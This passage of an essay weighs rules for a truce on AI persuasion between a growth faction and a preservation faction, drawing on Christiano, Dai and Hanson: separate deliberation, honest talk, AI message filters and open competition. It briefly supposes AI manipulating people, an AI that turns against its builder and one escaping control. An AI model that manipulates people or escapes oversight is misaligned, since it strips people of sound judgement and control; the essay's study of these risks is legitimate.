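| Rule | Correcting errors | Learning from opponents | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate apart | Each faction has to find its own errors | Almost none until they meet again | Falls the longer they are apart |
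| Talk without AI persuasion | Honest argument works, but slowly | Mostly continues | Depends on checking compliance |
| Use AI filters | Good for facts, risky for new moral ideas | Limited to what the filters let through | Higher for messages, lower for people who change |
| Compete openly | Corrects some factual errors, spreads catchy ones | Many arguments, all chosen to convert | Falls as persuasion improves |

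#### Deliberating apart

If Christiano's Alice and Bob split up to deliberate, they might still have dealings with each other, but they couldn't genuinely learn from each other.

Under separation, unlike the other rules, agreement between the factions would be stronger evidence that they are right. Suppose each faction has a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they reach the same answer separately, it has an 84 percent chance of being right. If one faction talked the other into its answer, the chance is still 70 percent.

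However, they may not agree. *Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be near each other, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. The growth and preservation factions don't even start from the same spot. Each could also spend decades building on an early mistake, with nobody outside the faction to challenge it.

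Factions that separated to reflect would find it difficult to meet again. Suppose the growth faction returns after 50 years with a new argument for settling every planet. The preservation faction can't easily tell whether the growth faction discovered this argument or designed it to convert them. Christiano recognised that either party might have turned hostile while they were apart, which could make it very hard to negotiate in good faith before both had reached the limits of technology. He suggested two approaches that he called exotic. The parties could share details of their histories, or each could join new communities built for the purpose, with origins that both could trust. A reader also pointed out that if people spread into space while deliberating, some ships would end up where they could never communicate with the others again.

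Short separations would avoid much of this. The factions could work apart for a year, exchange written arguments on an agreed date, and then meet to discuss them. They would still do some thinking independently but have less time to become strangers.

#### Talking without AI persuasion

If the factions keep talking but give up AI persuasion, Omar can still tell Ingrid why he supports growth, and she can still tell him what he has overlooked. Each can also question the other side's AI under the consent rule. People can find errors through honest argument, though some errors would take longer to find because no AI would bring the right argument to the right person uninvited.

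This rule fits better than the others with Torges's account of becoming. He thinks AI should act less like an oracle or a scientist and more like a mentor, coach, friend or artist, and that people will have to learn to tell whether its influence serves or undermines them. An AI that isn't trying to persuade people of a particular conclusion could play these roles under the pact.

The rule is hardest on those who can't speak for themselves. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that much moral progress came from mistreated groups campaigning for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and a company could design digital minds that never complain. If nobody thinks to ask about these beings, an AI that speaks for them may have no permission to raise the subject. Human campaigners could still raise it, but they might struggle to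 explain very unfamiliar arguments, a difficulty the essay compares to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The pact could reduce this loss by letting a joint panel publish questions that neither faction has asked, with the best answers from each.

The factions would probably trust each other more than they would under open competition, but they would still have reason to be suspicious because a subtle slant is hard to detect.

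#### Letting filters decide what gets through

Dai tried to imagine a filter that could protect people even when the other side cheats. Christiano's AI would model what Dai might naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI attack had compromised him. Because people change their minds naturally, the filter would also have to predict how Dai's views were likely to develop.

Dai worried that he might change his mind in a direction the filter didn't predict. His own AI might then warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and could get him blocked, so he might keep quiet. If everyone were in this position, moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought.

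For example, suppose Ingrid spends three years studying ice caves and concludes that she values them for the chance that life will begin there, so a lifeless moon where life could never begin needs no protection. This could be an important step towards a compromise with the growth faction. But it is an unusual view for a committed preservationist, so other preservationists' filters might flag it as a sign that the growth faction had manipulated her. A filter built in 1750 from the opinions of respectable slave-owners might likewise have flagged a slave-owner who turned against slavery.

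A bad filter might also be impossible to repair. Dai pointed out that if people tried to improve the filters together, no one could tell a sincere proposal from an attempt to weaken someone's defences. A discussion on Forethought's podcast raised a related problem with AI that does moral reasoning for us. If people keep rejecting conclusions that seem weird, they could lock in something mediocre.

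Christiano replied that his filter would instead judge a message by its effects rather than by whether its sender was malicious or compromised. This is an improvement, because Ingrid's new view would pass the filter if it contained no false claim or threat. But he accepted that when the dispute is about morality itself, his filter would look a lot like the one Dai described. He also suggested telling an AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This would protect people from manipulation, but it would also stop their AI from learning anything from an opponent's moral experience.

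Filters would do less harm if they added warnings instead of blocking messages. Omar's assistant could say, "This message leaves out two studies," and still let him read it. It shouldn't say, "Ingrid no longer sounds like herself." With these limits, filters would be a useful addition to honest conversation, especially for checking facts.

#### Competing openly

Without restrictions, Ingrid would hear many arguments, including some that no human would have thought of. AI might quickly correct her factual mistakes where the truth was easier to argue for. Nobody could decide which ideas she was allowed to hear, so Hanson's worry about central control would apply less.

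But her values would depend partly on which AI was more persuasive, and she would have little reason to think a convincing argument was sound. One reader of Christiano's proposal worried that persuasion could become strong enough to block deliberation altogether. Small communities whose members trusted each other could still think together, but they couldn't pass on what they learned, because no one outside would trust them. An open contest could therefore convert many of the factions' members and then leave the factions almost as isolated as if they had deliberated apart.

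Conversation without AI persuasion, supplemented by fact-checking filters and occasional periods apart, seems the best of these rules. It preserves the most learning as long as people trust each other enough to talk. If trust broke down completely, temporary separation would probably be better than an open contest.

### Whether a truce protects bad values

A truce can also help mistaken views persist. If the preservation faction is wrong about untouched planets, the pact removes one of the pressures that might have made it reconsider.

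Dai asked whether human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. He thought that societies without such pressure can easily backslide or drift. People hold some beliefs partly to show which group they belong to, so beliefs may change as aimlessly as clothing fashions. He added that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can disrupt good habits without anyone intending it.

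Christiano accepted that competition is useful in some ways. He imagined three people who would normally lose influence but would keep it if nobody had to compete. Alice never thinks seriously about what to do with her resources. Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps reaching insane conclusions. Charlie is careless, and given enough time he will build an AI that turns against him or drive himself mad. Christiano found it a bit scary to imagine a world where the only remedy is to wait for such people to change.

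Some historical evidence suggests that outside pressure changes moral views. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions the countries that abolished the slave trade under pressure from Britain. Another of its examples is the Mormon Church, which was under pressure from the US government when it gave up polygamy in 1890, after the Church's president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. But the essay points out that pressure can push values either way. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people might regard that as progress.

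Much of this pressure was economic or military, and a pact on persuasion wouldn't stop economic competition. If Bob's community has false beliefs about engineering, its bridges will still collapse and its members may still leave. These pressures may not correct its moral errors, because a society can be rich and mistaken about the value of a planet. Honest argument is one of the few things that could correct such an error, and the pact allows it. Skill at AI persuasion is a poor test of moral truth, so the factions probably lose little ability to correct errors by giving up hidden steering, though they lose more by restricting uninvited arguments.

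The problem becomes more serious if people stop dying. *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers the possibility that moral progress, as the physicist Max Planck said of scientific progress, needs new generations who aren't attached to the old views. People who lived indefinitely could hold the same values for millions of years, and they might also choose their children's values. A truce would then protect views that would neither die out with their holders nor be challenged by younger people, so each faction would have a much stronger reason to expose itself regularly to its opponents' arguments.

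### How much value is at stake

Dai guessed in 2021 that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value, partly because people would fall for bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 percent from easy failures and another 10 percent from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. If so, removing all competition would lose about 5 percent of the future's value, as much as 50 million years of delay at his estimated rate. A truce that did this would be worthwhile only if it prevented a larger loss from manipulation. The factions' pact should have a lower threshold, because it leaves most competition in place.

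Dai's guess could count for or against a truce. If he is right that competition made good reasoning possible, a truce could do much more harm. But he also expects manipulation to do much more harm, so restraint could prevent a larger loss too. He challenged Christiano to explain why nearly everyone would eventually give up their bad ideas, and mentioned people he knew who were convinced that fraud had decided the 2020 US election and whom he couldn't persuade otherwise. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding would be permanent. Both were guessing, so these numbers can show how much depends on the question but can't settle whether the factions should sign.

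Christiano's explanation of the likely failures may be more useful than his percentages. He thought the easy failures would come mainly from people locking in a poor view rather than from ordinary mistakes in deliberation. He was therefore most inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. If people can't make a mistake permanent, others have more time to talk them out of it.

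### Norms worth keeping

Four norms would preserve much of the protection while leaving room for people to discover that they were wrong. Each has a cost.

Members should have a right to seek out rival views. Jonas, the doubting preservationist, could then question the growth faction's AI even if his leaders objected. MacAskill's account of the long reflection requires something like this, since he considers certain forms of free speech crucial for better ideas to spread. The drawback is that some people who seek out rival arguments will adopt an idea they can never give up. Others will find good arguments and leave their factions, and leaders who can't accept this want their members' loyalty more than they want a reflection.

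Anyone who uses AI to persuade should disclose the aim. Disclosure gives people a reason to ask what the AI left out, but it also weakens good arguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosure roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, and nothing suggests that only the bad arguments lost force. Suspicion could also spread to everyone who uses AI to write. The factions could limit that suspicion by requiring disclosure only when someone has chosen the conclusion in advance, and not when someone uses an assistant to tidy up a letter.

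The pact should have an end date or regular reviews. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* explains how short commitments can grow. A country might pause AI development for a month, find it needs more time, and extend the pause by another month, then by several. This is easier to agree to than a pause of decades, and each extension can take account of what people have learned since the last. But a government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. The body enforcing the persuasion pact could entrench itself in the same way, especially if it influenced what people heard about its performance.

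Much depends on whether the pact continues or ends when the factions disagree at a review. If it continues, either faction can keep it going forever, which is the veto that worried Hanson. If it ends, either can return to persuasion as soon as its AI is stronger. Letting it end seems safer if a ban on irreversible decisions continues for several years afterward. A faction that left the pact to win a quick vote would then have to wait, giving its opponents time to reply. However, both factions would need to prepare for a return to persuasion before every review.

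People shouldn't make irreversible commitments soon after an AI has persuaded them. In Hackenburg's experiments, most of the AI's effect faded within ten months, so waiting a year would remove most of the influence of a single conversation. The rule should cover launching probes to other galaxies, making one's own beliefs unchangeable, and signing treaties that AI systems would enforce forever. Hanson's reply showed that people disagree about what counts as irreversible, so the factions would need to agree on a list beforehand.

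A rule that disqualified individual voters, such as recent converts, would be easy to abuse. The growth faction could remove a preservationist's vote by converting her, and someone would have to inspect her conversations to find out whether she had converted. It would be fairer to delay the decision for everyone. The factions could require two votes a year apart, with no AI advocacy on the question in the months before either vote. A faction could still try to wear people down with repeated conversations earlier in the year, and no experiment has shown how long the effects would last.

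A year's delay matters very little in deciding whether to settle distant galaxies, but it could be disastrous if an asteroid were approaching or an AI system were escaping control. The pact would therefore need an exception for emergencies, but a faction with a persuasive AI would have a strong incentive to convince people that an emergency existed. An independent panel could allow temporary measures while keeping the ban on permanent ones. In a few emergencies, only an irreversible step would work, and the factions would have to accept either the risk of acting too late or the risk that someone had persuaded them to take that step.
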